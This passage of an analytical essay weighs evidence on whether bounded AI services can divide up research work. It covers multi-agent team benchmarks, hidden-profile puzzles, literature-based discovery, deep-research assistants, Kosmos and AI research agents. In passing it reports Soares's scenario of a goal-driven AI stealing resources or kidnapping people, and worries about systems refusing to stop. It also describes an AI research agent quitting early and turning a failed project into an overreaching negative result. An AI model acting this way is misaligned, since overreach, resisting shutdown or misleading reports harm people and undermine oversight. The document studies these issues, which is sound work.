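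The researchers, from Google and MIT, tried nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared one model working alone with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the members worked separately and the system simply joined their answers together. A centralised team had a coordinator who handed out the work and combined the results. In a decentralised team, the members discussed the task, and a hybrid team had both a coordinator and some discussion. Every arrangement had the same tools and instructions.

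The table gives the average success rate of the tested models when each worked alone, and the relative change in that rate with the best and the worst kind of team.

| Task | One model alone | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
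| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

On average, teams made almost no difference (−0.3%), but this average combines a very large gain and a very large loss. In financial analysis, teams with a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. One helper looked at regulation and news, another at company filings and another at the effect on operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. A single model went through the same sources one after another and covered less.

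Dividing up a crafting task had the opposite effect to dividing up the finance task. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, a player looks up the recipe, places six blocks on a grid and crafts the item. A coordinator had one helper look up the recipe and another check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and everybody could already see the inventory. Only the third helper did anything useful. The messages used up effort that a single model would have spent on the task, and each move changed the situation that the next move depended on. Kim and colleagues scored the two tasks as almost equally complex (0.41 for finance and 0.42 for crafting), so they attribute the opposite results to the fact that each crafting step depends on the last. One earlier study that they cite found that after ten interactions, team members' pictures of their environment overlapped by only 34%.

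The finance result gives some support to Drexler's view that a coordinator needs only a modest share of what the specialists know. But the view depends on work that can be divided. In the finance task, helpers can study revenue, costs and regulation separately and combine their findings at the end. The designers of the chemical plant cannot do this so easily, because each specialist's choice limits the others'. Much integrative reasoning probably involves both kinds of work, with evidence that people can gather in parallel and decisions they must make in sequence.

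Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to help less where a single model already did well, with the turning point at a success rate of about 45%. This threshold is rough. On the office tasks, a single model succeeded 63% of the time, yet a team that discussed the work still did slightly better. Their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results it had not seen, although it identifies the best arrangement in 87% of cases. If the pattern holds, teams will lose their advantage on any given task as models improve. They would then matter mainly on tasks still too hard for one model, which may well include the ones that interest Drexler.

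Teams whose members worked independently succeeded 37% of the time, averaged over the tasks, compared with 47% for a single model. These teams did not compare their members' answers, whereas Meyerson's system threw out every answer that lost the vote. Centralised teams, in which a coordinator checked the helpers' work, contained mistakes much better. By a measure based on the extra work that failures caused, independent teams multiplied errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. However, teams failed only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single model, so the larger figures reflect wasted effort more than wrong answers.

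### Paying for the extra thinking

A team of four may do better than one model just because it does four times as much computing. Kim and colleagues tried to rule this out by giving every arrangement the same maximum total number of rounds, so each team member had fewer rounds than the lone model. But by their own figures, teams still used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single model, and centralised teams used nearly four times as many. The losses in the table are convincing because teams did worse on crafting despite the extra tokens. The gains are harder to interpret. In finance, some of the improvement may have come from the extra reading rather than the division of labour, and a single model with four times the tokens might have achieved part of it.

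In June 2025, Anthropic published a report on the multi-agent research system it sells. A lead model, Claude Opus 4, plans an investigation, sends several copies of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 to search at the same time, and writes an answer from what they find. The system did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test, but it used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. On a test of difficult web searches, Anthropic's engineers found that the number of tokens used accounted for about 80% of the variation in performance.

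The engineers see this as a reason for using teams. One model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so several can read more between them. This helps with broad searches, but the gain comes from reading more and does not show that dividing a judgement improves it. The report advises against teams whose members all need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and says that most programming offers less scope for parallel work than research does. This agrees with the results of Kim and colleagues, whose teams did slightly worse than one model at fixing software.

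Stricter comparisons have been less favorable to teams. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which debate between several models did not reliably beat asking one model the same question several times and keeping the most common answer, and a study in which the benefit of teams shrank as the underlying models improved. On single-shot exercises, such as writing one short function, adding members helped steadily because votes cancelled out mistakes. In a long task, an early mistake can affect everything that follows, and a vote at the end comes too late to correct it.

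Adding members to a team eventually creates more work than it saves, even when the work divides well. Frederick Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tests for the same effect in teams of models that build web applications. Token use per member fell until teams reached about eight members, then rose as coordination began to dominate, while total use kept growing. This result concerns token use, so it does not show that a team of eight builds the best application.

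### Facts that nobody mentions

In the finance tasks, any helper could look up any document, but in many organisations each person knows things that nobody else can look up. Psychologists have studied this situation since 1985 with a puzzle called a hidden profile. Each group member gets some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has. The common facts point to a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by combining the private facts. The members do not know which of their facts are private.

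Human groups do badly at pooling information that is divided among their members. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups spent much more of their discussion on facts that everybody had than on private ones. These groups were also significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave such puzzles to groups of language models. In one puzzle, four models choose among three refuges. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One model knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that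 a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire is blocking the truck. Each private fact means little without the one it pairs with, but together the four rule out the bridge and the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which people can still reach by its driveway.

Their benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 puzzles of this kind, on subjects that include healthcare and organisational planning. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single model given all the facts from the start. The groups did worse even though they used more computing, since several models discussed each puzzle over several rounds.

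The groups failed almost entirely because the models did not share their private facts. Once a model mentioned those facts, the group could draw the right conclusion from them. Usually, though, the models discussed information they all had, agreed too early, and did not consider that others might have facts they had not yet mentioned. Longer discussions did not fix this, and larger groups did worse. Neither a model's size nor how well it reasoned alone reliably predicted a group's success.

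Li, Naito and Shirado also ran three of the puzzles with people. Among people given only part of the information, 12.5% chose correctly before discussion and 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% of people given all the facts. Groups of GPT-4.1 went from 0.8% to 23.3% with discussion, and the same model given all the facts reached 73.3%. The model did better than people when it had all the facts and gained about as much from discussion, but its groups finished lower because they started near zero.

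Simple rules for how the models should communicate improved the results substantially, which is encouraging for services. Service designers already fix the form of the output, so they can require a service to report every relevant fact it has before recommending anything. *Consilience* continues this line of work and proposes a method for controlling communication within a group. It starts from the premise that adding members or rounds of discussion does not guarantee better reasoning, and that existing methods work well mainly when the members already share most of the information.

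*BASIS* (2026) tries another approach on the same 65 puzzles. It tells each model to consider what the others might know or lack, and why they might recommend what they do. It also warns the models against treating disagreement as deception. That advice suits HiddenBench, where no member has a reason to lie, but it would be risky for a client who buys services from competing suppliers, some of whom might prefer to withhold an inconvenient fact.

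Rules that make everybody report everything are easy to follow when each member has one private fact, but a toxicologist advising on the chemical plant cannot list everything that toxicologists know, and has to guess what will matter to the engineers. The novel summaries failed similarly when a model dropped details whose importance nobody could see from one chapter. Exchanging questions can help, as it does between human specialists, but it takes time and brings back the communication limits that make some problems inefficient to divide.

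### Problems with one right answer

HiddenBench is much better at detecting failures to share information than failures to combine it. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the puzzles, and the researchers kept a puzzle only if the same model, given all the facts, solved it at least 80% of the time. Of 200 candidates, 57 passed this test and a second check that no model could succeed on partial information. The filter ensures that a group's failure comes from its discussion, but it also removes puzzles that the model often fails even with all the facts. The finding that models combine facts well once they have them is therefore partly a result of this selection.

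Combining information is also simple in these puzzles. A model that knows about the fire and the truck can rule out the tunnel without deciding how much risk to the supplies a safer route is worth, or making any other value judgment. When the cancer charity chooses among a hundred proposals, people who agree on every fact may still disagree about how to weigh a small chance of a cure against a near-certain improvement in care. That choice has no answer key, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether a coordinator can make it well from its helpers' reports. The financial analysis test comes closest, but its benchmark covers the work of an entry-level analyst.

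It is hard to avoid limiting experiments to tasks with known answers, because researchers need those answers to run hundreds of comparisons and trust the scores. But this limitation probably favours some arrangements over others. Voting works best when correct answers look alike. An argument over strategy may be most valuable when it turns up an option that only one member thought of, which a vote would discard.

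The experiments also did little to test Wentworth's objection that the hard part is deciding where to divide. Wu and colleagues divided novels by a fixed rule, Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, and HiddenBench specified who would receive which fact. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, the coordinator chose how to split the work, but it had to split it even when the task was better left whole. A coordinator outside the laboratory could give the whole crafting task to one helper. If the best arrangement is as predictable as the 87% figure suggests, a fairly simple rule could often choose it for tasks like those tested.

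When teams lost in these comparisons, they lost to another bounded service. Like each team member, the single model was given its task from outside, had a fixed number of rounds and a definite end, and carried no aim over to another task. It often did better because it kept the whole problem in view. The results for crafting and software therefore favour giving a job with connected parts to one broad service over splitting it among narrow ones. They do not compare either arrangement with a system that pursues a goal of its own for months, since every system in these experiments stopped when its task was over.

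## Can synthesis across fields be delivered as a finished report?

Synthesis across fields looks like the easiest of the three hard tasks to package, because the client can ask a question and the work ends with a report. The harder part is judging which connections between findings from different fields are worth anything. People had this difficulty when they did similar work with library indexes, decades before large language models existed, and the far more powerful systems of 2026 still have it.

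### Fish oil and cold fingers

In 1986 Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist, suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold cuts off the blood supply to the fingers and toes. He got the idea by noticing that two groups of medical researchers who did not cite each other had each published half of the argument, and he ran no experiments. According to Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, he called such findings "undiscovered public knowledge".

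Swanson's method, now called literature-based discovery, is to find three topics, A, B and C, where one set of articles links A to B, a separate set links B to C, and no article links A to C. The searcher then proposes that A affects C. In Swanson's case, C was Raynaud's syndrome. According to *EpiphaNet*, a paper on later software of this kind, he first found a few reports that patients' blood was unusually thick and their red cells unusually stiff. He then searched articles about these blood properties whose titles did not mention Raynaud's, and learned that dietary fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. His argument joined 25 articles about fish oil and blood to 34 about blood and Raynaud's.

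*A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* reports that Swanson compared the titles by hand. He and Neil Smalheiser later wrote a program called Arrowsmith to do part of the work. The user names one or two topics, and the program searches MEDLINE, an index of biomedical articles, for linking terms. The service is bounded because it takes a request, returns a list and stops.

Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah tested fish oil on 32 patients in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). The patients took either fish oil or olive oil, 12 capsules a day, and the researchers timed how long cold took to stop blood flow in a finger. After six weeks the median time in the fish-oil group rose from about 31 minutes to 47. Fish oil helped patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no underlying disease, but not those whose Raynaud's came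 from another illness. In a letter to a journal, Swanson wrote that the trial supported his main point about unconnected literatures.

Fifteen years later, Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, found only five papers that mentioned both Raynaud's and fish oil. Three were about mining text and one was the trial. The fifth found no significant effect in patients with a syndrome that has Raynaud's among its symptoms. So the most famous success of literature-based discovery is a hypothesis that one small trial partly confirmed. Developers nevertheless tested later programs by checking whether the programs found the same link, and Bekhuis explains that the field's only other agreed standard was expert opinion.

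Wren also showed how hard it is to pick out the link. He connected any two of 112,805 biomedical terms that appeared in the same MEDLINE record, which gave about 10.9 million connections, or about 190 per term on average. An average term therefore has about 190 × 190 = 36,100 two-step routes to other terms. In practice, most of the network is within two steps of a term, because some of its neighbours, such as "blood", have very many connections.

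A program can rank the candidates by how many intermediate terms they share with the starting topic, but this favours vague terms. Wren preferred to measure whether two terms appear together more often than chance would predict:

$$\frac{P_{AB}}{P_A\,P_B}$$

Here $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the shares of records that mention each term, and $P_{AB}$ is the share that mentions both. If two unrelated terms each appear in 10% of records, they should appear together in 1%, which gives a score of 1. If they appear together in 5%, the score is 5. Wren treated an indirect link as only as strong as the weaker of its two steps. Fish oil ranked 1,025th on the list for Raynaud's when he counted shared terms, and 1,512th by his own method. Someone who started at the top of the first list and spent ten minutes on each candidate would need about 170 hours to reach fish oil.

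Arrowsmith shortens its lists by ignoring several thousand common words and letting the user restrict the search to a category, such as dietary factors. But a user who knows to choose dietary factors has already made some of the discovery. The program meets the first three conditions for a bounded service, which concern form, budget and aims, but the fourth, the quality of the result, depends mostly on the user.

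### From one question to a cited report

Language models can do the reading that Swanson did himself. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several Chinese companies offer research assistants that take one question and return a long report with citations. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) uses the logs of OpenAI's Deep Research to describe how it handles a client's request for a report on a company's shares. The assistant splits the request into numerical parts, such as past accounts, forecasts and valuation, and qualitative parts, such as the company's main risks and its advantages over competitors. It works out what data each part needs, then repeatedly plans, searches, reads, extracts facts, combines them and checks the result. When it has enough material or has used up its allowance, it writes the report and stops.

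Some assistants divide this work among several calls. Anthropic's multi-agent system splits up the searching, while LongCat-DeepResearch, from the Chinese company Meituan, uses separate calls to research each section and then an editing stage to combine the sections.

These assistants easily meet the conditions on budget and on carrying no aim over to the next task, as long as the product stops once it delivers the report. The client and developer can also agree on the report's form in advance, but they may still misunderstand each other about its content. For example, someone who asks about a medical treatment probably wants to know about side effects and cost, even if the question mentions neither.

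### Scores for finding, supporting and combining

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether assistants meet such unstated needs in *ResearchRubrics*. People wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 questions without help from a model, and the project took more than 2,800 hours of human work. The leading assistants, including OpenAI's and Google's, met less than 68% of the criteria on average. They failed mostly because they missed context that the question implied and reasoned poorly about what they had found.

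Later evaluations test the stages of the work separately. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the relevant material a report covers. They built maps of linked topics from Wikipedia, wrote questions about parts of each map, and had a model check which links the reports explained. Claude Opus 5 scored highest of the 16 systems, at 57%. The maps contain thousands of details and the questions were deliberately broad, so the 43% it missed may include details a reader wouldn't need. The score is also weak evidence of whether a report drew the right conclusion from what it covered.

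*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scored nine assistants separately on evidence, reasoning and synthesis. Evidence covers the quality of the sources and how well they support the claims, and synthesis covers how well the report combines its findings to answer the question. GPT-5.5 did the scoring, using 1,099 human-reviewed criteria. The table gives the scores out of 100.

| Assistant | Evidence | Reasoning | Synthesis |
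|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| LongCat-DeepResearch | 84 | 83 | 79 |
| Kimi Researcher | 77 | 70 | 67 |
| Claude Research | 70 | 52 | 58 |
| MiniMax Agent | 61 | 47 | 46 |
| GPT Researcher | 59 | 36 | 47 |
| DuMate Deep Research | 50 | 35 | 38 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 46 | 36 | 28 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 40 | 16 | 14 |
| Average | 64 | 50 | 50 |

Synthesis scores are much lower than evidence scores mostly because of the scoring method. The judge scored reasoning and synthesis only by comparing pairs of reports, so one assistant's gain was another's loss, and the nine assistants had to average 50 however good their reports were. The evidence score also includes an absolute check of each report. The table can therefore show that LongCat's reports combined their findings better than Gemini's, but not whether either did it well.

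CompareDR shares several researchers with LongCat-DeepResearch, which ranked first in reasoning and synthesis. However, CompareDR's automatic scoring was checked against people's preferences on 80 pairs of reports and agreed on 69 of them overall.

### Twelve hours of Kosmos

Kosmos gives more direct evidence, because outside scientists checked individual statements in its reports. Rodriques and Hinks announced it in November 2025, in the launch notice *Kosmos*, as the product of Edison Scientific, a new commercial spin-out of the research organisation FutureHouse. The technical paper *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

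A scientist gives Kosmos a research objective and a dataset, and Kosmos works in cycles for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it runs up to ten tasks at once, some analysing the data and others searching the literature. It adds summaries of the results to a shared, structured record, which it uses to choose the next cycle's tasks. Edison calls this record a "world model", though it is stored outside the language models. An average run reads 1,500 papers and writes 42,000 lines of code. When Kosmos judges that it has met the objective, it writes three or four reports, in which every statement links to a paper or to the code behind it.

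In one run, Kosmos investigated why neurons in a brain region called the entorhinal cortex are especially vulnerable in old age. In gene-activity data from mice, it found a gene that was unusually active in these neurons and became less active with age. Its literature search showed that the gene belongs to a family that keeps a certain fatty molecule on the inner side of the cell membrane. Kosmos then tested whether related genes made up for the loss, and found that nine of them had also become less active. It proposed that the molecule ends up on the outside of the cell, where it prompts the brain's immune cells to eat the neuron. The scientists who had collected the data had not thought of this explanation. The same pattern appeared, more weakly, in another group's data.

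This is real synthesis across genetics, cell biology and immunology, but Kosmos is less reliable than the example suggests. Scientists checked 102 statements from three of its reports and found 79.4% accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% for those based on the literature, but only 57.9% for synthesis statements, which interpret the findings together.

These percentages correspond to 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19 statements. With only 19 synthesis statements, the 95% confidence interval for the synthesis figure runs from about 36% to 77%. The gap is probably not due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. The scientists also tested each kind of statement differently. They tried to reproduce the data analyses, but for synthesis they judged whether a statement was a reasonable inference from the rest of the report.

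In one synthesis statement that failed, Kosmos concluded from data on cooled mice that the brain remodels its membranes to protect itself in the cold. Certain fats made up 31.0% of a class of membrane molecules in the cooled mice and 30.0% in mice kept warm. The reviewer pointed out that the figure for untreated mice, 30.6%, did not differ significantly from either, and that such a small change might not affect how membranes work.

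Seven academic groups that worked with Kosmos estimated that a full run did, on average, the equivalent of about six months of their own research. A run saves time only if checking its output takes less time than that. Mitchener and colleagues report that an average run produces three or four accounts of discoveries, with about 25 claims each. If about a fifth of the claims are wrong, as in the sample, a client receives between 15 and 21 false ones without knowing which they are. The links let an expert trace any claim to its origin, but Mitchener and colleagues say no automated method can reliably determine whether a claim is accurate, new and important.

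### Format, model or judge

The bounded format may partly explain why synthesis is weak. A service that works from one question cannot find out halfway through what the client meant. The original Kosmos did not let scientists intervene during a run, and the direction it chose was sensitive to how they worded the objective. White, Skarlinski and colleagues (2026), in *How We Built Kosmos*, recall that a question about taking two Claritin allergy tablets in a day led Kosmos to build a complex model of how the body processes the drug. The bounded format may also help explain why assistants missed unstated needs in ResearchRubrics, since a short exchange with the client might have revealed them.

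Edison has since moved away from the finished report. According to White and colleagues, the new Kosmos discusses the approach with the scientist, takes feedback, and may email them about relevant new papers a day after answering. It also explores papers and ideas while idle. Most of this needs only persistent state, and a client could still set an end date for work that includes these conversations. Exploring while idle comes closer to pursuing an aim without anyone restating it. White and colleagues give no new accuracy figures, so the change shows what Edison thinks its customers want, but not that a persistent system combines evidence better.

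The failed statement about the cooled mice has little to do with the format. The scientists who judged the synthesis statements were told to assume that the summary of context was correct, so errors from earlier stages do not explain the low score. Kosmos had the relevant numbers and drew too strong a conclusion from them. A longer run would not obviously have helped. The academic groups found more valuable results as a run went from five cycles to 20, but this concerns how much Kosmos found, not whether it interpreted the findings correctly.

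Mitchener and colleagues blame the system's judgement, especially its tendency to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. They hope to train it to have better "scientific taste". If they are right, better models should write better syntheses within the same bounds. DRBench Pro offers indirect support: Huang and colleagues ran seven models through one fixed research procedure with the same budget, and coverage ranged from 32% to 48%. But the procedure matters as well. Qwen3.8 Max covered 48% in this set-up and 37% with its own provider's web search, although the fixed procedure had the advantage of searching Wikipedia, the source of the answers. Both set-ups were bounded, and neither result measures synthesis directly. We cannot separate the effects of model and procedure in the CompareDR scores, because each assistant has its own model and its own procedure.

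The evaluations may also be at fault. A search test can compare an answer with a known one, but *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) notes that research reports have no uniform criterion of success. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, describes developing automatic measures of synthesis that match expert opinion as the main open challenge. Experts also often disagree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports, and two experts judging the same pair agreed only 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

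A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose one report in each pair really is better, and each expert independently recognises it with probability $q$. Two experts then agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, which equals 0.58 when $q = 0.7$. Now suppose that reviewers of individual statements were just as unreliable, and that a share $a$ of a system's syntheses were sound. The reviewers would accept

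$$0.7a + 0.3(1-a) = 0.3 + 0.4a$$

of them. A measured 58% would then mean that 70% were sound, and even a perfect system would score only 70%. Kosmos's reviewers probably did better than this, since judging one inference is easier than comparing two long reports. But unreliable reviewers would make any system that is right more than half of the time look worse than it is.

Model judges have similar trouble. Wu and colleagues made 40 reports deliberately worse and had people confirm that they were worse, but their evaluator detected only 19. When they repeated part of the evaluation with other judges, DeepSeek's model ranked the assistants in the same order as GPT-5.5, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of only 0.4 with GPT-5.5's. The evaluator did agree with people more often about synthesis (72.5% of pairs) than about evidence (58.75%), so synthesis may be no harder to judge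 than the use of evidence, at least when the judge is comparing two reports.

As with strategies and research plans, developers can usually reward a model only for how good a synthesis looks, so poor judging can also make the models worse. Zitnik (2026) notes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that AI has improved results on long-open problems in mathematics, where a system can check large numbers of candidates at almost no cost. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Swanson's proposal was tested about two years later in a trial of 32 people, which answered part of the question. A developer would need thousands of such answers to teach a model which connections between fields are worth pursuing.

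## Can choosing research directions be made a service?

Kosmos and the other research assistants start from a question that a person has chosen. That person gets even less feedback than someone judging a synthesis. A funder, for example, eventually sees what a chosen project found but never learns what the rejected ones would have found.

### Drexler's answer for biomedicine

Soares imagined telling a superintelligent system to cure cancer without harming anybody, and warned that it might still steal resources or kidnap people for its experiments. In the Future of Humanity Institute report, Drexler replies that curing cancer involves many tasks done by different people. Some develop techniques, run experiments and model biological systems, while others allocate money, manage projects and review competing proposals. Patients and physicians decide on treatment, and regulators, legislatures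 and citizens' groups supervise all of this work. Drexler expects different AI systems to take over the technical and managerial jobs one by one.

Setting a direction then becomes several smaller jobs. One service could compare proposals, another could describe what each would mean for patients, and a third could predict which parts people would object to, so that busy supervisors know where to look. Law, ethics and institutional rules already require human oversight of spending, experiments on living subjects and clinical use. Drexler therefore counts oversight as part of the task, so a system that skipped it would leave the task incomplete.

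He found it hard to imagine developers treating all of cancer research as a single task for one generic system. Developers now give entire research projects to one general model, though these projects are much smaller than all of cancer research. People can still list the tasks that make up research. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides research at a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current systems automate each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. The list doesn't show that the tasks can be done well separately.

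Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave a reason to doubt that choosing research directions can be made a service. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he argued that people know more than they can tell, and that a scientist can sense that a problem is promising before being able to say why. If that sense comes from years of work in a field, a service that starts afresh with each request may lack it. But Polanyi's earlier paper *The Republic of Science* (1962) partly supports Drexler. It compares researchers to people working on one jigsaw puzzle, who do best when each watches the others and takes whatever step has just become possible. On that account, science finds its direction without anyone planning the whole, although every participant is an experienced scientist.

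Choosing research directions involves at least four jobs: proposing questions, ranking them, noticing partway through that the question was wrong, and deciding to stop. The evidence differs a good deal among them.

### Proposing questions

AI researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. AI systems have since become good at producing plausible ideas, at least when someone has set the topic.

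Google's AI co-scientist is an early example. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language, and several copies of a model work on it. Some propose hypotheses, some review them, and some combine or refine the best ones (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025, *Towards an AI co-scientist*). The system returns a ranked list of hypotheses, so it has the form of a bounded service.

The system suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia. Experts selected candidates from its list, and several of them inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. In another test, scientists at Imperial College London asked it how a family of genetic parasites had spread among so many species of bacteria. They already had an answer but had not published it. The system's top hypothesis matched theirs, that the parasites attach themselves to the tails of different viruses. But the team had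 already described the parasites taking tails from viruses in a 2023 paper, so part of the answer was in print. The scientists also supplied the question, which may have been the more valuable contribution.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave a system more freedom. They had Claude Opus 4.8 try to answer the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when tabular data has shifted from what a model is used to. The system had six days, $3,000 of model use and money for computing. The researchers who had posed the questions then graded its papers as conference submissions. Kirgis and colleagues call the system an agent, but it worked like a bounded service with a long horizon.

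Both researchers found the system's opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, and its literature review impressed them. They still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. If they had seen only the opening hypotheses, they would have had a much better impression of the system.

Results like these make it useful to test choosing a question separately from carrying out the research. When a system does both and writes a weak paper, the fault may lie in the idea, the execution or both. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark for research systems, uses directions supplied by the scientists who wrote the original papers.

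### Ranking them

The co-scientist ranks its hypotheses with a tournament. Two hypotheses at a time face each other in a simulated debate, a model picks the winner, and the system updates both ratings by the Elo method used in chess. If hypothesis A has rating $R_A$ and B has $R_B$, the method expects A to win with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A hypothesis rated 200 points above another is expected to win about 76% of their comparisons. The rating measures how well a hypothesis does when a model judges it, which may not match how likely it is to be true. Google checked the ratings on difficult science questions with known answers and found that higher-rated answers were more often correct, but research proposals have no known answers to check against.

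*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested models and human experts on two versions of a study's abstract, one with the real findings and one with altered findings. Models chose the real version 81% of the time on average, and human experts 63%. A funder faces a harder problem, since nobody can write the two abstracts before the study, but the result suggests that broad reading helps predict how an experiment will turn out.

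*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to the choice a funder makes. Forecasters saw two ideas for the same problem, such as two ways of getting past a model's safeguards, and had to predict which would do better on benchmarks. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, with a tool for finding related papers, was right 77% of the time. OpenAI's o3, without that training, did no better than chance. On ideas about language processing, 25 human experts were right 49% of the time and the trained system 64%. The system's accuracy on unpublished ideas was also about 64%.

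This result counts against the claim that only long engagement teaches people which ideas will work. The experts had that engagement and did no better than chance, while the system learned from a record of past results and could make each prediction in one bounded call. But the experts were judging other people's ideas quickly, and the system's training required thousands of comparisons with clear winners. The test also covers only which of two methods performs better, whereas a charity choosing between a cheaper screening test and a study of how tumours spread has to decide which result would matter more.

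People don't rank research very consistently either. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. A ranking service therefore doesn't have to be very good to improve on a hurried committee. It may have to be much better to improve on a good research director, but it is hard to tell who is a good research director without waiting years for results.

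### Noticing that the question was wrong

The two runs by Kirgis and colleagues failed mainly after the first results came in. In the project on tabular data, the system considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, usually after small tests on artificial data. It had more than 100 hours left before the deadline but never changed its approach again. Instead, it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could work. Viet Nguyen, who had posed the question, called this inference "a huge leap".

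Small tests make this failure likely. Suppose two of the six approaches were sound, and each test had a 30% chance of showing that a sound approach worked. A system that tested each approach once would then discard both sound ones with probability $0.7^2 = 0.49$. A researcher who suspected the tests were too weak would run larger ones before giving up, and the system had the money to do so.

The system also had repeated warnings from a second copy of the model, which reviewed the drafts and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. This reviewer raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The system responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. It could have started over with a fresh copy that knew nothing of the failed approaches, but it rarely did.

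These runs support Soares's view that coping with surprising results is a difficult part of research, but they don't show that a persistent goal would have helped. The system already kept its files and assignment for six days. Its problem was closer to too much persistence, since it stayed with an approach after its reviewers had rejected the result. The researchers disagree about whether this reflects poor creativity, poor judgement or a tendency to stick to an early view.

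A service might handle this better if a person or a simple program required a fresh start after three bad reviews. The new call would receive the question and the failed results, but not the old draft. Nobody has tested this rule on these projects. In a related arrangement, a separate copy of GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the paper whenever the system stopped early and sent the review back to the system. This produced much the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues also can't tell whether the AI reviewers could recognise a good paper, because both papers the reviewers saw were bad.

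The bounded format may have done some harm too. The system had to hand in a paper and could not report that the project had failed, which Kirgis and colleagues think may have pushed it towards writing up a negative result. A client who specifies the form of the output in advance should also allow the service to answer that the question needs to change.

### Deciding to stop

A budget guarantees that a service will stop, but somebody still has to judge whether it should stop sooner. The persona project had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. Both projects spent less than half of their budget for model use, although the system could check its spending at any time and had been encouraged to use the full amount. In one project, the system announced that it was finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

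When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, the model made the opposite error. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Most of the money went on trying out hypotheses, and only a few hundred dollars remained when it began writing.

These systems mostly managed their time badly, whereas critics of long-running AI worry about systems that refuse to stop. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models learn from human writing how long work takes, and misjudge how much they can do in an hour. In another test, PostTrainBench, testers had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue every time it stopped early. A client can correct such errors more easily than a refusal to stop. A funder can renew a project in stages, and a program can restart a system that quits early, as long as somebody can tell whether the extra work is likely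 to help.

There are good reasons not to generalise far from two projects. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers. Some team members were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without people. The team published the reviews and checked its main result with another model, but Anthropic has released stronger models than Opus 4.8 since the runs.

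### Who steered?

When an AI system makes a discovery, it can be hard to tell how much of the direction came from people. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) reported a new system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, found with "only high-level direction from our scientists". The system has a run of repeated DNA similar to that of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.

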